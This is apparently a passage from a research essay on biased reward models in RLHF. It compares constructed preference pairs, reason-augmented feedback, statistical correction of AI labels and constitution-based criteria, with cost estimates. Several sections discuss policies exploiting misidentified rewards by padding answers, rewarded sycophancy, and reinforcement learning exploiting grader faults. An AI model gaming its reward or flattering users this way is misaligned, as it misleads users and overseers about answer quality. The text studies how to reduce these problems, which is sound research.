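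The two formulas have the same loss on every training pair, so more such pairs wouldn't help choose between them. The constructed pair does distinguish them. If people choose the padded version 60% of the time, the score gap must be 0.41, which gives length a weight of about 0.2 and facts a weight of 0.8.

That calculation used human votes, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues always labeled the version with the feature as the loser. The premise is therefore a good argument for constructing pairs, but it doesn't show that researchers should decide the winner in advance.

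Ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out. In the example, that holds as long as the policy keeps to 100 words per fact. But training on $r_B$ rewards the policy for padding beyond that. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that optimising a wrongly learned reward generally drives the policy away from the reward's training data and into regions where predicted reward is high but true reward is low.

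The main objection is that facts and length are never perfectly correlated in practice. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), knowing people's choice probabilities for all possible comparisons would determine the optimal policy, provided people see everything relevant and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Real datasets cover only some comparisons, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that they identify reward differences only on those. Still, if a few short answers are full of facts, the data contain the necessary information, and the question is how many pairs it takes to extract it. In a linear regression on two features with correlation $\rho$, the number needed for a given precision grows by the factor

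$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

This is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. At moderate correlations, more data is a reasonable remedy.

A reward model has a harder task than a regression because it must also learn to recognise the features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on UltraFeedback answers with scores for truthfulness and instruction following, using a formula to label the pairs. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, then tested the models on pairs where it was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% after training with no correlation, 59.7% at 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the 0.6 condition is realistic. On test pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test set would reveal little of the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe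 this as a statistical difficulty, not a fundamental failure of identifiability.

Raters could also supply the missing information by giving reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in one task and always blue in another, and the test swapped the colours. Their method projects the reward model's representation onto the direction of a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger". It then trains the model so that this component accounts for the choice and the remaining components score both options equally.

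| Training pairs per task | Picking up, choices only | Picking up, with reasons | Placing, choices only | Placing, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 74.7% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| 2,000 | 69.3% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 92.0% |

The reward model was more accurate when trained on 200 pairs with reasons than on 2,000 pairs without them. With 1,000 pairs, giving reasons for only a quarter of them still produced 78.3% accuracy. Hwang and colleagues conclude that ordinary pairs soon reach a ceiling, but accuracy was still rising at the largest dataset size. The choices and reasons were also synthetic. Real raters may be less reliable, since people in Wu's experiment rarely noticed when he presented answers they had rejected as the ones they had chosen.

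### How much data does each approach need?

The figures in the third premise measure different things. The hundreds of constructed pairs targeted surface features such as jargon, while the estimate of 100,000 pairs is for narrowing a gap in values between reward models built on different language models. Nobody has measured how many constructed pairs it would take to narrow that gap, or how many human comparisons it would take to fix a preference for jargon.

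In the equal-sized comparison by He and colleagues, ordinary pairs alone produced over half of the improvement on one benchmark, so a hundredfold difference in efficiency seems unlikely, at least for the biases they tested.

Much also depends on which ordinary pairs developers add. In an experiment for the larger Skywork collection, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set and saw almost no improvement, while curated pairs steadily helped. They estimate that an annotated pair costs \$0.10 to \$0.70. At those prices, 100,000 pairs would cost \$10,000 to \$70,000, and 1,000 would cost at most \$700.

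The pair counts understate the work that targeted calibration requires. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 300 human judgements per feature to measure how far a reward model departed from people, and each new bias needs its own measurement and pairs. At 1,000 pairs per bias, a hundred biases would also take 100,000 pairs. The premise is most convincing when a developer has one or two known problems to fix.

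### Can developers name the bias and its proper size?

Some biases are unknown until a policy exploits them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and offers a method that doesn't require identifying biases in advance. It splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A second network learns to predict people's choices from the unused part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. Another network reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that the unused part can hold details such as length.

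Yang and colleagues report that this reduces sensitivity to length and sycophancy. But the method sorts information by whether it helps predict the labels. If raters reward flattery, flattery helps predict the labels, so it belongs in the part that determines the score.

Rewarding a desirable property is another way to avoid listing biases. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how closely an answer relates to its prompt. A decoder tries to reconstruct the prompt's representation $x$ from the answer's representation $u$, with an error of

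$$\lVert Lu + b - x \rVert^2$$

where $L$ and $b$ are learned. A small error means the answer is on topic. Training on several answers to each prompt teaches the decoder to ignore style, which varies while the prompt stays the same. With 20,000 prompts and four answers to each, the decoder favoured an original answer over a restyled version 87.7% of the time. It did worse with 80,000 prompts and one answer to each, so variety helped more than extra prompts.

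Adding this relevance measure to reward-model training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. But relevance is not the same as quality, and the decoder did no better than chance at telling human-preferred answers from rejected ones. Refusals of harmful requests can look off topic, so Lu and colleagues ignore the measure when the chosen answer seems much less relevant than the rejected one.

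Constructed pairs can help with unknown biases if they vary quality instead of the bias. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses rewrites that change one real quality and leave all spurious features alone. Since both answers have the same length and tone, the reward model can't learn to favour either feature from the pair. The resulting bound on the error doesn't grow with the number of spurious features. In practice, language models change more than instructed, as Reber and colleagues showed, and someone still has to list the qualities.

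Even a known bias may have no single proper size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, where the ideal differs between summaries and creative writing. One can write the value of length as

$$r(x,y) = -c_x\,(\ell - \gamma_x)^2$$

where $\gamma_x$ is the best length for that kind of prompt and $c_x$ is how much length matters. Extra words improve an answer shorter than $\gamma_x$ and harm a longer one. A uniform penalty might improve the summaries and spoil the stories.

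Only readers can say where $\gamma_x$ lies, so the fourth premise depends on human judgement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers change how they collect preference data, by constructing pairs that vary chosen features systematically and asking people to judge them.

### Using human labels to correct AI labels

Simply pooling human and AI labels doesn't work well. Banerjee and colleagues spent \$13,000 on various mixtures and compared the resulting policies with those trained on one source. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better single source. On summaries, for example, the Llama policies had win rates of 52% to 56% with mixtures, 59% with human labels and 72% with AI labels.

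Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use the human labels to estimate the AI labeller's errors. The AI labels $N$ pairs on its own, and it also labels $n$ pairs that people have judged. The corrected loss is

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

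where $\ell$ is the DPO loss, $\hat z$ the AI's label and $z$ the human one. The weight $w_j$ is larger for human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. When the person and the AI agree, the bracket is zero, so only disagreements change the loss.

The same subtraction works for a simple average. Suppose the AI prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 pairs that people have also judged, it prefers the longer answer 15 points more often than they do, so the corrected estimate of the human rate is 55%. The training method doesn't require anyone to identify length as a bias, because the loss includes every kind of disagreement. But the method treats the raters as correct, so it keeps any bias they share.

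It also helps only if the AI agrees with people often enough. In the example, an estimate from the 500 human labels alone would have a margin of error of 4.4 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of 3.6 points if the AI and the raters disagree on 18% of pairs, but 5.2 points if they disagree on 37%. In the second case, it would be better to ignore the AI labels.

Xia and colleagues tested the method by planting a different bias in the AI labels for each of three tasks. A fifth of the labels were "target" labels standing in for human ones. A sentiment model produced them for the film review task, and Claude Haiku 5.5 produced them for the other two. The last three columns show win rates, judged by the model that produced that task's target labels.

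| Task | Planted bias | AI agreement with target | Uncorrected mixture | Corrected | Target labels only, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | First answer listed | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Longer answer | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Answer the AI itself finds likely | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to full target labelling. With a GPT model as judge, the gains were slightly smaller, at 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue. Each result comes from one training run, and the dialogue gains are within the margin of error. Win rates also don't measure how much of the planted length bias remained.

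The agreement rates are low enough that the AI labels may not have helped at all. The main comparisons don't test this, because none of them includes a policy trained on the target fifth alone. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies a similar correction to image models, includes such a control in its design.

### Limiting what the reward model can learn

A correction based on human labels can't remove a bias that the raters share, but restricting the reward to stated criteria can. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the score is a weighted sum,

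$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where $\phi_k$ is an AI grader's score on criterion $k$. A language model drew up 329 criteria from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the experiments used 89 of them. Preference data determine the weights, but a bias can enter only through the listed criteria.

The grader tests for sycophancy by getting a second answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, then checking whether the model's judgement has changed. If the model praises a poem in both answers, the praise isn't sycophantic. This largely avoids penalising warranted agreement, which was the main danger of Shapira and colleagues' penalty.

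The penalty also covers contrarian answers:

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda\,(\phi_{\text{sycophancy}} + \phi_{\text{contrarian}})$$

The second criterion scores how far an answer shifts away from the user's view to look independent, so a policy can't earn reward by replacing flattery with reflexive disagreement. Training policies on feedback about poems and maths solutions reduced sycophancy there and also in feedback on written arguments.

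Developers can also constrain the sign of a weight. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. If developers rule out positive values, biased preference data can shrink the penalty to zero but can't turn it into a reward.

The criteria also limited the gender bias in the job experiment. One criterion measures whether a person's gender changes the recommendation, but none records which gender benefits, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype. The recommendations of its policies barely changed as the labels became more biased. But the comparison somewhat favours this method, because the researchers fitted its weights to 200 biased pairs together with unaltered rankings from three other tasks, and fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on 400 biased pairs alone.

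These results come from fairly mild optimisation, in which the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set. Reinforcement learning might exploit faults in the grader or behaviour that no criterion covers. *From Constitutions to Control* notes that the weights could come from human preferences instead of AI feedback. People would then decide how much each criterion matters, while developers would decide which criteria could count in an answer's favour.

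### The missing equal-budget comparison

No published experiment appears to test both remedies on the same reward model with equal budgets. The closest match on cost is the study by Banerjee and colleagues, which compares human preference data with AI-labelled data.

They priced a human comparison at \$1.30 and an AI-labelled pair at about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. \$1,000 therefore bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 AI-labelled helpfulness pairs. They fine-tuned three language models on the preferred answers, applied DPO, and had an AI judge compare the models' answers with reference answers. At every budget from \$100 to \$1,000, the AI-labelled data did at least as well as the human data. With \$13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best result from AI-labelled data on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

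Training on small human datasets sometimes made performance worse. The Qwen model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human preference pairs, and recovering took about 6,000 pairs.

The result depends on the price of human labels, which Banerjee and colleagues estimated from an older project. At the prices Liu and colleagues report, the same money would buy roughly 2 to 13 times as many human-labelled pairs. The judge may also have similar preferences to the AI labeller. The judge agreed with each of two human annotators on 66% to 78% of comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Most importantly, the study measured win rates, not bias, and none of its data targeted a named feature.

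The missing experiment would be affordable because 1,000 human comparisons cost about \$1,300 even at the higher price. Researchers could train copies of one reward model on three sets of 1,000 pairs: ordinary pairs that people labelled, constructed pairs that people labelled, and constructed pairs in which the bias feature always loses. They could measure each copy's miscalibration and general accuracy, and the confidence and sycophancy of policies trained on its scores. Comparing the two constructed sets would show how much of the benefit comes from constructing the pairs and how much from fixing the winner in advance.
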